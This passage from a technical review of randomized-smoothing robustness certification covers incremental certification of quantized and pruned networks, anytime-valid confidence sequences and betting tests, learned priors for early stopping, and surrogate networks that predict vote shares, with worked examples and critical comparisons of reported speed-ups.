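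Counting disagreements requires both networks' predictions on the same noisy images. Running both networks would take two passes per sample, so Ugare and colleagues keep a cache from the first certification. For each input, the cache stores the top class, the bound L, the old network's prediction for each noise sample, and the random seeds that generated the noise.

1. Regenerate the first n_p noise vectors from their seeds.
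2. Run the new network on the resulting noisy images.
3. Count how many of its answers differ from the old network's cached predictions.
4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson upper bound U from this count.
5. Return the cached class with radius σΦ⁻¹(L − U), or abstain if L − U is not above one half.

The cache takes less than 2 megabytes in the largest experiment, whereas storing the noise itself would take about 60 gigabytes for 100,000 samples of one ImageNet image. Reusing the cached predictions halves the work compared with drawing fresh noise for both networks. Without them, the method would often be slower than starting again.

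### One input certified both ways

In the example where the old network gave 80% of 100,000 votes to the top class with σ = 1, the lower bound L is 0.796 and the radius is 0.83. The user then quantizes the network and draws 1,000 samples. The new network also returns the top class on 80% of these samples, and it disagrees with the old network on two of them.

For two disagreements in 1,000 samples, the upper bound U is 0.011. Subtracting U from L leaves 0.785, which gives a certified radius of 0.79. Certification from scratch, which uses only the 800 votes out of 1,000, gives a lower bound of 0.761 and a radius of 0.71, even with the same total failure probability of 0.002. It would need about 6,100 samples to match the incremental radius.

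The advantage depends heavily on how close the vote is. The next table assumes 1,000 new samples, with the two networks disagreeing on two of them, except in the last row, where they always agree.

| Votes for the top class | Incremental radius | Radius from scratch | Samples needed from scratch to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.14 | 7,900 |
| 80% | 0.79 | 0.71 | 6,100 |
| 95% | 1.53 | 1.45 | 2,700 |
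| 99% | 2.01 | 2.00 | 1,100 |
| 100% | 2.46 | 2.50 | 900 |

When p_A is close to 1, estimating it takes as few samples as estimating ζ, because both probabilities are near 0 or 1. Estimating ζ then only adds a second source of error. The method therefore switches to ordinary certification when the cached bound L is above a threshold γ, drawing fresh noise and computing a lower bound directly from the new network's votes. Ugare and colleagues tried several values of γ on validation images and chose 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet. The choice had little effect on the average certified radius (ACR) of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, which stayed between 0.438 and 0.446 for every threshold they tried between 0.9 and 0.999. It doesn't affect the number of forward passes either, since both routes use n_p samples.

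Ugare and colleagues measured only radius estimation, but the same calculation suggests a larger gain on the fixed-radius task for inputs near the threshold. For r = 0.5 and σ = 1, the threshold is 0.691. If the old network gave 70% of its 100,000 votes to the top class, its lower bound is 0.6955, so the new network can be certified if U, the upper bound on how often the two networks disagree, is at most 0.004. Showing this takes about 1,700 samples if they never disagree, or about 8,000 if they disagree 0.2% of the time. Certifying the new network from scratch takes about 24,000 samples for an even chance of success. Inputs far from the threshold gain little because they already need few samples to certify.

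### How the failure probabilities add

The incremental certificate uses two confidence bounds. L exceeds the old network's true p_A with probability at most α, and U falls below the true ζ with probability at most α_ζ. A false certificate requires at least one of these errors, so by the union bound its probability is at most α + α_ζ. The union bound holds even if the errors are dependent, so the procedure can compute both bounds from the same noise.

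Ugare and colleagues set both probabilities to 0.001, so the new certificate has a failure probability of 0.002. They used the same failure probability for the baseline, which certifies from scratch. A user who wants CERTIFY's usual 0.001 can recompute L from the cached predictions at 0.0005 and use 0.0005 for the disagreement bound, without any new forward passes.

Their proof covers the incremental route in isolation, but the cached bound L also determines which route an input takes. An input whose p_A is above γ can get a false certificate by the ordinary route with probability up to 0.002. If L falls below γ, the input can also get one through an error in U, with probability up to 0.001, so the total could in principle reach 0.003. Running the ordinary route at 0.001 instead of 0.002 brings the limit for these inputs back to 0.002. For inputs with p_A below γ, the excess is about two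 in a million.

The guarantee also assumes that nobody used the cached noise to choose the new network, but the method is meant for comparing versions. An engineer who tries ten pruned networks and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements has chosen partly by luck. For a given input, the probability that at least one of the ten disagreement bounds or the shared L is wrong can be up to 0.011. Setting α_ζ to 0.0001 for each version brings this back to 0.002, and takes about a third more samples when the networks never disagree. Because the versions share L, the certificates of all ten may be wrong for any image where L is too high.

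### Measured speed-ups

In their main experiment, Ugare and colleagues certified the original networks on 500 images from each data set at σ = 1, with 100,000 samples per image. They then quantized the weights to 8-bit integers (int8), certified the new networks with 5,000 to 50,000 samples, and compared how long the two methods took to reach the same ACR.

| Network | ACR reached | From scratch | Incremental | Speed-up |
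|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | about 0.565 | 2.91 hours | 0.71 hours | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.875 | 27.82 hours | 22.45 hours | 1.24 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.90 | 53.93 hours | 40.58 hours | 1.33 |

The fourfold figure in the paper's abstract comes from CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where certification is slowest and a saving would help most, the method cut the time by 20–25%.

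A wider comparison used fewer samples to keep the running time manageable, with 10,000 for the old network and 100 to 1,000 for the new one. It covered two 16-bit formats, fp16 and the less precise bf16. The speed-ups are averages over the range of average certified radius (ACR) that both methods reached.

| Network | σ | fp16 | bf16 | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
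| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 1.39 | 1.13 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 2.85 | 2.41 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.74 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 3.02 | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
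| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2 | 2.04 | 1.69 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.01 |

For int8, the speed-ups on CIFAR-10 ranged from 1.29× at σ = 0.25 to 2.65× at σ = 1. On ImageNet they were 1.19× at σ = 0.5 and 1.43× at σ = 1.

The method works best when votes are close, and more noise makes them closer. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, 36% of inputs at σ = 0.25 had a cached bound above γ and got no benefit from the cache, compared with only 3% at σ = 1. But a larger σ also lowers accuracy, so raising it is a poor way to get a better speed-up. The smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.6% between these two noise levels.

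Heavier pruning reduces the speed-up because it changes more answers. After 20% pruning, the average bound on ζ was 0.02 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 to 0.09 on ImageNet. For the input with 80% agreement, subtracting 0.08 shortens the radius from 0.83 to 0.57, whereas certifying from scratch with 1,000 samples gives 0.71. The incremental method therefore took about 15% longer than certification from scratch in two ImageNet rows of the paper's table. Both rows list a speed-up of 0.87, although the paper's text gives 0.99 as the lowest for pruned networks.

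The speed-up also depends on the size of the original sample. For ResNet-20 with int8 weights at σ = 1, it rose from 2.65 to 4.31 to 5.85 as the old network's sample grew from 10,000 to 100,000 to a million. With bf16 weights, it fell from 2.41 to 2.40 to 1.25. A likely reason is that extra samples bring U closer to ζ but can't reduce ζ itself, so once sampling error is small, even slight disagreement between the networks reduces the radius more than a direct estimate would.

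### What the comparison leaves out

The published times exclude the old network's certification. Ugare and colleagues reason that it would add the same time to both methods, which is fair if the user needs the old certificates anyway. A user who certifies the old network only to build the cache comes out ahead only after saving more samples on new versions than the old network took. Suppose that certification from scratch takes 50,000 samples per image and the old network took 100,000. With a speed-up of 4.1, the user comes out ahead at the third new version. With the ImageNet speed-up of 1.33, this happens at the ninth.

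The cache also helps only with inputs it contains, so it speeds up evaluating successive networks on a fixed test set but not certifying a new image sent to a deployed system.

The advantage shrinks as the new sample grows, because the incremental radius cannot exceed the old one. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, the incremental method was still faster with a new sample 70% as large as the old one. At 75%, certification from scratch reached a higher ACR than the incremental method could. The crossover occurs at a smaller sample size when the networks disagree more. For the input with 80% agreement and a ζ of 0.002, it is about 28,000 samples, or 28% of the original 100,000.

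This ceiling is a particular problem when choosing between networks. If a modified network is more robust than the original, the incremental certificate can't show it, because L − U is always below L. Differences from the original lower a network's score even if they do no harm. On ImageNet at σ = 1, pruning 20% of the weights lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy only from 48.8% to 47.8%, while the average bound on ζ was 0.08. Ranking candidates by their incremental ACR therefore partly ranks them by similarity to the original. An engineer could use the incremental method to discard weak candidates and then certify the remaining few from scratch.

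Counting only the samples on which the old network returned the top class A and the new one didn't would reduce this penalty. The method counts every disagreement, including those where only the new network returns A and those where the networks return two different classes other than A. Neither kind can lower p_A, so leaving them out gives a bound that is still valid and never worse. The cached predictions already contain the information needed. If half of the disagreements are of these two kinds, the deduction from L falls by nearly half.

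### Other changes to a model

The proof does not assume quantization or pruning, so the method could also certify a network after further training. It would help only if the new network still agreed with the old one often enough. Training that corrects many mistakes will change many answers, and the results for 20% pruning suggest that even 5% to 10% disagreement can remove the benefit.

Later papers on retraining take approaches that don't reuse noise samples. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) changes training so that a verified network stays correct, as far as possible, while it learns new data. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to a model's weights instead of its inputs. Its certificate covers all weight changes within some radius, so it can guarantee in advance that a small fine-tuning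 update won't destroy the model's abilities. It doesn't cover changes to the input, so a user who needs adversarial robustness still has to certify the fine-tuned model's answers separately.

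## Stopping as soon as the data decide (2024–2026)

The staged test can stop only at four preset sample counts, and input-specific sampling must discard its pilot votes to keep CERTIFY's guarantee. Both restrictions exist because the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Voráček replaces it with bounds that hold after every sample, so a user can check the votes at any time, count all of them, and stop as soon as there are enough to decide.

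### Why repeated checking inflates the error

Suppose a class's true probability is exactly one half, so any certificate for it is false. The user allows an error of 5%, recomputes the ordinary lower bound after every sample, and stops as soon as the bound exceeds one half. Within the first 20 samples, the user can stop with a false certificate at six different sample counts.

| Samples | Votes needed | Chance of error at this check alone | Chance of an error so far |
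|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 9 | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 13 | 10 | 4.6% | 7.9% |
| 16 | 12 | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| 18 | 13 | 4.8% | 9.9% |

Every check stays within 5% on its own, but after 20 samples the user has had a 9.9% chance of a false certificate.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals I₁, I₂, I₃ and so on, one after each sample, with

P(p_A lies in I_t for every t) ≥ 1 − α.

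An ordinary confidence interval's coverage guarantee applies to one t at a time. In a confidence sequence, a single error probability α covers all the intervals together, so the user can intersect each new interval with the earlier ones so that the lower bound never falls.

In the fixed-radius task, the user certifies r once the lower end exceeds the threshold Φ(r/σ), and abstains once the upper end falls below it. A false certificate requires the lower end to exceed p_A at some point during sampling, which happens with probability at most α. This bound holds whatever the user's reason for stopping, even if they stopped because they liked the result or ran out of time. The guarantee is pointwise, like CERTIFY's. The same sequence covers every radius at once, so a user can try ten radii without dividing α by ten.

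### Checking at 1, 2, 4, 8 samples

Voráček's first construction computes a new interval only when the number of samples reaches a power of two. The k-th check, at 2^(k−1) samples, uses a failure probability of α/(k(k+1)). These probabilities add up to α, because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and all the terms except the first cancel. By the union bound, all the lower bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α. The same applies to the upper bounds. The intervals can be randomized Clopper-Pearson intervals.

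Between checks, the user keeps the last interval, which is still valid but somewhat too wide. Checking after every sample would keep the interval up to date but leave much less α for each check. If each check's share of α falls as 1/t², the check at 100,000 samples is allowed a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. On the doubling schedule, the check at 65,536 samples is only the 17th and is allowed α/306, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

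The schedule's first four checks use four fifths of α, although with the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound no check before the 16th sample can certify anything. This waste has little effect because the number of samples needed depends on the logarithm of the failure probability. Starting the schedule at 16 samples would raise the failure probability allotted to the check at 65,536 samples from α/306 to α/182, which would reduce the samples needed by only about 4%.

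In the experiments, Voráček enlarged the sample by a factor of 1.1 between checks and used shares of 5α/((k+4)(k+5)), which also add up to α. Smaller steps shorten the delay but need more checks, so each check is stricter. The method is not very sensitive to this choice. Mnih and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2008 without constructing confidence sequences explicitly.

### Betting against each candidate probability

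The second construction tests each possible value p of the top-class probability by betting against it. Before each noise sample, the bettor splits all their wealth between a vote for the guessed class and a miss. A correct bet on a vote pays 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet on a miss pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake. These odds are fair if p is the true probability.

Suppose that the bettor stakes a share q̂ on a vote and 1 − q̂ on a miss. A vote then multiplies the wealth by q̂/p, and a miss multiplies it by (1 − q̂)/(1 − p). If the true probability is p, the expected multiplier is

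p · q̂/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q̂)/(1 − p) = q̂ + (1 − q̂) = 1.

On average, the bettor neither gains nor loses, whatever the stake. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Starting with a wealth of 1, after t samples with H votes the bettor has

W_t(p) = (product of the shares staked on the outcomes that occurred) / (p^H (1 − p)^(t−H)).

Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can make the bettor rich. For a non-negative martingale that starts at 1,

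P(W_t reaches a at any time) ≤ 1/a.

This is because the bettor could stop on reaching a, and stopping can't raise the expected wealth of a fair game above 1. If the probability of reaching a were above 1/a, the runs that reached it would alone bring the average above 1. With α = 0.001 and a = 1/α, the wealth from betting against the true p_A has a probability of at most 0.001 of ever reaching 1,000. The procedure therefore rejects any candidate p once the wealth from betting against it reaches 1/α, and the remaining candidates form the confidence sequence.

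Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues describe the general theory in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. The theory uses betting wealth as a measure of evidence that stays valid at every stopping time.

The stakes determine how fast the wealth grows when p is wrong. If the bettor knew the true probability q, staking exactly q on a vote would give the fastest long-run growth, a rule called the Kelly criterion. Staking everything on the likelier outcome would maximise the expected wealth, but a single surprise would then wipe it out. Since q is unknown, Voráček estimates it before each sample as

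q̂ = (H + ½)/(t + 1),

where H and t count the votes and samples so far. The extra half keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1, where one surprise would mean bankruptcy.

In this example, the guessed class gets 11 of 12 votes, losing only the fourth. The last column uses 0.691, the threshold for a radius of σ/2.

| Sample | Outcome | Share staked on a vote | Wealth against p = 0.5 | Wealth against p = 0.691 |
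|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vote | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 2 | vote | 0.750 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | vote | 0.833 | 2.50 | 0.95 |
| 4 | miss | 0.875 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 5 | vote | 0.700 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| 6 | vote | 0.750 | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| 7 | vote | 0.786 | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| 8 | vote | 0.813 | 3.35 | 0.56 |
| 9 | vote | 0.833 | 5.59 | 0.68 |
| 10 | vote | 0.850 | 9.50 | 0.83 |
| 11 | vote | 0.864 | 16.4 | 1.04 |
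| 12 | vote | 0.875 | 28.7 | 1.31 |

At α = 5%, the procedure rejects a candidate once the wealth reaches 20. For p = 0.5, this happens at the twelfth sample. The user who kept rechecking the ordinary bound would have stopped at the eighth, with 7 votes out of 8, when the wealth was 3.35. At α = 0.001, the wealth has to reach 1,000, which it does at the 19th sample if every further sample is also a vote.

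The stakes don't depend on p, so one set of stakes serves the separate games for every p between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the wealth is a convex function of p, lowest at the observed vote share. The remaining candidates for p therefore form a single interval, and a binary search finds each end.

The wealth depends only on the number of votes and misses, not on their order, so for a given threshold a user can compute in advance how many votes are enough at each sample count and reuse the list for every image. For example, at α = 0.001 and a threshold of 0.691, 88 votes out of 100 or 758 out of 1,000 are enough to certify. The statistics then take almost no compute compared with the forward passes.

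### The price of being able to stop

A bound that holds at every sample count must be looser at any given count than a bound that only has to hold there. The next table compares the radii from the ordinary bound at a fixed n and from the betting sequence, for σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

| Samples | 80% agreement, fixed n | 80% agreement, betting | Full agreement, fixed n | Full agreement, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
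| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 2.46 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 3.20 | 3.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 3.81 | 3.65 |

The loss is at most 9% here and shrinks as the sample grows. A user who knows they will draw exactly 100,000 samples should still use the ordinary bound.

Up to a constant factor, the width of an ordinary interval is √(log(1/α)/t). Voráček proves that the widths of the two sequences are at most of the order of

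- √((log(1/α) + log log t)/t) for the doubling schedule
- √((log(1/α) + log t)/t) for betting.

No confidence sequence can avoid the log log t term. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the observed vote share keeps deviating from p_A by about √(2p_A(1 − p_A) log log t / t), however long sampling continues, so intervals that shrank faster would eventually miss p_A. The term is small in practice, since log log t is only 2.4 at 100,000 samples.

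Unlike betting, the doubling schedule is therefore optimal in the long run. But for an input with full agreement, the betting sequence gives the higher lower bound until the doubling schedule's check at 32,768 samples, and most decisions at a fixed radius need far fewer samples.

### The best possible test, and why close votes stay expensive

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in book form in 1947, is a standard for judging these methods. It assumes that the user knows the threshold p and the true probability q, and only has to decide which of them produced the votes. After each sample, it divides the likelihood of the votes under q by their likelihood under p, and it stops when the ratio is large or small enough. This ratio is the wealth of a bettor who stakes q on every vote. Wald's test needs the fewest samples on average for its error rates, but nobody can run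 it for certification because q is the unknown p_A.

The logarithm of the ideal bettor's wealth grows on average by

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

per sample, so reaching 1/α takes about log(1/α)/D samples. The betting sequence needs more because it has to learn q along the way, which adds about ½ log(πt/2) to the required log-wealth. These are approximate sample counts for r = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, where the threshold is 0.691.

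| True p_A | Outcome | Wald's test | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | certify | 19 | 25 |
| 0.95 | certify | 33 | 43 |
| 0.80 | certify | 230 | 335 |
| 0.75 | certify | 830 | 1,280 |
| 0.70 | certify | 40,000 | 74,000 |
| 0.60 | abstain | 370 | 550 |

The plain doubling schedule certifies the first input at its 32-sample check. At p_A = 0.70, a sample size fixed in advance would have to be about 111,000 for a 99.9% chance of success. The betting sequence needs 74,000 samples on average, without knowing p_A in advance, but that is still a lot for one image.

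Every method needs many samples when the vote is close. When q is near p, D is roughly (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the number of samples. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a paper on controlling the error rate of language models, proves that any sequential test on yes-or-no data needs a number of samples at least proportional to log(1/δ)/gap², where δ is the permitted error and gap is the distance to the threshold. At p_A = 0.692, even Wald's test would need about 10 million samples on average.

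Voráček illustrates slow growth with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. A bettor who stakes a net 2% of their wealth on heads each time gains about 2% every 100 tosses. The paper gives 4% because it treats a 2% loss as a division by 1.02. In fact, 51 gains and 49 losses of 2% multiply the wealth by 1.02. The bettor therefore needs about 35,000 tosses to reach a wealth of 1,000 against the claim that the coin is fair.

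A user needs to cap the number of samples per input, and the cap strongly affects the average number used. Suppose that p_A is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a test set, with the same threshold of 0.691 and a cap of 100,000. By the formulas above, about 1.5% of inputs reach the cap undecided and use half of all the samples, and the average is about 3,000 per input. Quadrupling the cap would roughly double the average but settle less than another 1% of the inputs. A low cap is usually better for certifying a whole test set.

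### Measured against the staged test

Voráček compared both sequences with the staged test of Horváth and colleagues on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-40-2 trained on noisy images with σ = 1. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide whether an image is certifiable at radius r. Voráček then retrained the network and repeated the experiment.

| Network | r | Staged test | Union-bound sequence | Betting sequence | Staged ÷ betting |
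|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 | 3.7 |
| First | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 | 1.7 |
| First | 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 | 2.2 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 | 1.9 |
| Retrained | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 | 1.4 |
| Retrained | 2 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 | 1.2 |

The betting sequence used fewer samples than the staged test in every comparison, but the size of its advantage varied. At radius 0.5, changing only the training run reduced the advantage from 3.7-fold to 1.9-fold. A few images with p_A close to the threshold probably account for much of this variation, since they dominate the average. In six similar comparisons for ℓ1 robustness, which measures a perturbation by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, the betting sequence needed 1.2 to 3.1 times fewer samples. Together, these results suggest that it will typically need about half as many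 samples as the staged test.

An average of 531 samples is a 188-fold reduction from CERTIFY's 100,000. Most of this reduction comes from stopping early in any form, because the staged test already reduces the number 51-fold.

Voráček attributes the difference to the even split of α and the large gaps between stages. The staged test's bound on false certificates is as rigorous as that of a confidence sequence, so the paper's term "heuristic" fits only how the test allocates samples. The staged test always abstains on inputs that its last stage leaves undecided, while a confidence sequence can continue sampling.

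Running times fell less than sample counts. With the first network, the time per image fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds at radius 0.5 and from 0.30 to 0.17 seconds at radius 2. Graphics cards work efficiently only on large batches, but an easy image may need just a few dozen samples. Voráček therefore filled each batch of 100 with noisy copies of several images, prioritizing undecided images with the fewest samples. This works for a test set or a busy service, but a user with a single image would process a full batch even if 25 samples were enough.

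The method also has to fix the guessed class before the count begins, as in the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. Choosing it with 100 separate samples adds only 0.1% to a count of 100,000, but nearly a fifth to a count of 531. A smaller first round would reduce this overhead but risk picking the wrong class and abstaining on an input that the method could have certified.

### Stopping when the interval is short enough

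When estimating a radius rather than testing it against a threshold, the user can stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough. Voráček measured how many samples this takes on average for 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1 and a two-sided confidence of 99.9%.

| Interval width | Union-bound sequence | Betting sequence | Staged intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21,513 | 20,918 | 81,080 |
| 0.02 | 49,198 | 47,215 | 94,900 |
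| 0.01 | 197,628 | 199,771 | 768,560 |

The staged version does badly because its interval can shrink only at the end of a stage. The two sequences perform almost equally, but the union-bound sequence does slightly better at the narrowest width, where the sample sizes are largest.

This task takes many more samples than the fixed-radius task, and the betting sequence also compares less favourably with a fixed sample. For an input with 80% agreement, the betting sequence needs about 168,000 samples to reach a width of 0.01. An ordinary interval needs about 69,000, but only if the user knows to choose that number in advance.

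The same width in p_A also leaves the radius far less certain when p_A is near 1. At σ = 1, a width of 0.01 makes the radius uncertain by 0.04 around p_A = 0.80 and by 0.41 around p_A = 0.99. A user can instead stop when the radii computed from the two ends of the interval differ by less than a set amount. But if all votes agree, the upper end stays at 1 and its radius is infinite, so this rule too needs a cap on the number of samples.

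Voráček argues that such rules solve the task of *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* with a real guarantee. They need no separate pilot, so they avoid counting its votes twice. But their criterion is stricter. Input-specific sampling limits the loss relative to a certificate from 100,000 samples, and for the 80% input at σ = 1 it needs 4,800 samples to keep this loss to 0.05. For the same input, the betting sequence needs about 83,000 samples to show that the certified radius is within 0.05 of the true radius.

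For radius estimation, the main benefit is that a user can report more than one radius, whereas CERTIFY allows only one report. The user can report a valid radius after 1,000 samples, keep sampling if it is too small, and report a larger one later, with a total failure probability of α across all reports.

### A learned starting point

The betting sequence starts with no information about the input and stakes half its wealth on each outcome. *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein, 2026) instead uses a small second network, the meta-learner, to predict a starting prior for each image. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of p_A, set before any votes are counted. The paper's sequential test is an E-process, a running measure of evidence that generalises the betting wealth. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability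 and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025), which uses betting to evaluate AI models, defines an e-value as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The test rejects the hypothesis when the e-value reaches 1/δ.

With a Beta(a, b) prior, the betting sequence stakes a share of (H + a)/(t + a + b) on a vote. Voráček's rule is the case a = b = ½. A prior with a = 19 and b = 1 starts by staking 95%, which suits an input that the classifier recognises easily, while one with a = 1 and b = 19 starts by staking 5%. The table shows how many samples it takes with each prior to certify an input with full agreement at r = 0.5, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

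| Starting prior | First stake on a vote | Samples to certify |
|---|---|---|
| True probability known (Wald's test) | 100% | 19 |
| Beta(19, 1) | 95% | 21 |
| Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 25 |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 184 |

The badly wrong prior needs more than seven times as many samples as the neutral one, but it doesn't make a false certificate more likely. In the expected multiplier, p cancels and leaves q̂ + (1 − q̂) = 1 for every stake. Betting against the true p_A therefore remains a fair game, so Ville's inequality applies unchanged.

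This property is valuable in a certified defence because the meta-learner is itself a neural network that an attacker can fool. If an attacker makes it predict a p_A of 0.99 for an image whose true value is 0.6, the chance of a false certificate is still at most α. The attacker can only waste samples, up to the user's cap. The guarantee would fail only if the prior depended on the noise samples that the test counts, or if the user ran the test with several priors and kept the most favourable result.

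A user who distrusts the prediction can hedge by giving half the starting wealth to the learned prior and half to the neutral one. The combined game is still fair. With the bad prior in the table, the hedged test certifies after 27 samples instead of 184. With the good prior, hedging adds only two samples, from 21 to 23.

Cullen and colleagues report a 20-fold reduction in samples compared with traditional methods, at similar certification performance. Early stopping probably explains most of this reduction. At a fixed radius, even a perfect prior can't beat Wald's test, so it could save at most the difference between Wald's test and the neutral betting sequence, which is 24% of the samples at full agreement, 31% at p_A = 0.80, and 46% at p_A = 0.70. Voráček's betting sequence, which has no learned prior, used 25 to 188 times fewer samples than CERTIFY's 100,000 in the six comparisons above.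 The 20-fold figure is therefore not evidence that a learned prior improves much on an ordinary sequential test. Comparing the two directly on the same network would show how much the prior adds.

### Allocating samples by risk

Cullen and colleagues also use early stopping to distribute computation according to the risk in an application, which they call resource triage. Their triage experiment on CIFAR-10 used an average of about 1,450 samples per image.

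Anytime-valid tests suit this purpose because the decision to continue can depend on anything, including facts unrelated to the votes. A driving system could stop early on an image of an empty field and keep sampling an image that may contain a pedestrian. If the graphics cards are busy, it could report the radius certified so far and resume sampling later, keeping the votes already collected.

The user can also set a stricter α for dangerous cases. For an input with full agreement at r = 0.5 and σ = 1, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the betting sequence's sample count from 25 to 45. However, the user must choose α for each input before seeing its votes, because relaxing it after a disappointing run loses the original guarantee.

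According to Cullen and colleagues, classic certification frameworks make this kind of triage impossible. That is true of CERTIFY with a single sample size, but the staged test and input-specific sampling already vary the number of samples by input. Neither lets the user change the plan during a run, because their error bounds depend on a schedule chosen before the counted noise samples are drawn. With a confidence sequence or an E-process, if an image is still undecided after 100,000 samples, the user can raise its cap and continue without starting again or using any additional α.

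## Replacing noisy runs with a prediction or a formula (2024–2026)

In *Halt Fast!*, a wrong guess of p_A only wastes samples, because the test still counts real votes. Two other methods put an estimate of p_A directly into the radius formula. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) gets the estimate from a second neural network, and Lin and colleagues get it from a formula that approximates the classifier's response to noise.

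Both methods still compute a Clopper-Pearson bound L, but it no longer bounds p_A. Write p̃ for the probability that the second network or the formula assigns to the top class. Then

L − p_A = (L − p̃) + (p̃ − p_A).

The first bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks with more draws and which the confidence level controls. The second is the approximation error, which does not depend on the number of draws or on α.

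### A network that predicts the votes

Bhardwaj and colleagues start with a classifier that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images. They run it on 100,000 noisy copies of each training image and record the share it assigns to each class. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict these shares from the clean image. The training loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

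To certify a new image, the procedure works as follows.

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class, or abstain if its lead is too small.
2. Run the surrogate once on the clean image and multiply its predicted shares by 100,000.
3. Abstain if the surrogate's top class is a different one.
4. Otherwise, treat the predicted count as if it were a real count, and compute L and the radius as in CERTIFY.

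This takes 101 forward passes instead of 100,100. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 18 to 25 milliseconds per image, depending on the size of the surrogate, compared with 11.5 seconds for sampling, a speed-up of 460 to 640 times. The table gives the ACR with their smallest surrogate, a ResNet-20.

| σ | 100,000 samples | 100 samples | Surrogate | Loss against 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
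| 0.12 | 0.275 | 0.124 | 0.244 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.435 | 0.206 | 0.390 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.275 | 0.494 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.271 | 0.499 | 8% |

Larger surrogates did no better, except very slightly at σ = 0.12.

The fourth step has no statistical justification, because the stated confidence covers the randomness of 100,000 votes that nobody drew. If the surrogate predicts a share of 0.95, the bound subtracts about 0.2 percentage points, which is the right margin for a real sample of that size. Multiplying the share by a billion instead of 100,000 would shrink the margin almost to zero and increase the radius without adding any information about the image.

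### Small errors near 1

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on p_A. In each row below, the surrogate overestimates the true value by 0.009, with σ = 1, α = 0.001 and a multiplier of 100,000.

| True p_A | Predicted | True radius | Returned radius | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.809 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.909 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.959 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
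| 0.99 | 0.999 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 0.67 |

In the last row, an error of less than one percentage point lengthens the radius by 29%. If the surrogate had predicted exactly 1, the radius would have been 3.81.

The training loss does little to prevent this. With two classes, mistaking a top-class probability of 0.99 for 0.999 gives about the same Jensen-Shannon divergence as mistaking 0.80 for 0.85, but it changes the ideal radius by 0.76σ instead of 0.19σ. The loss also penalises overestimates and underestimates alike, although only an overestimate can make a certificate false.

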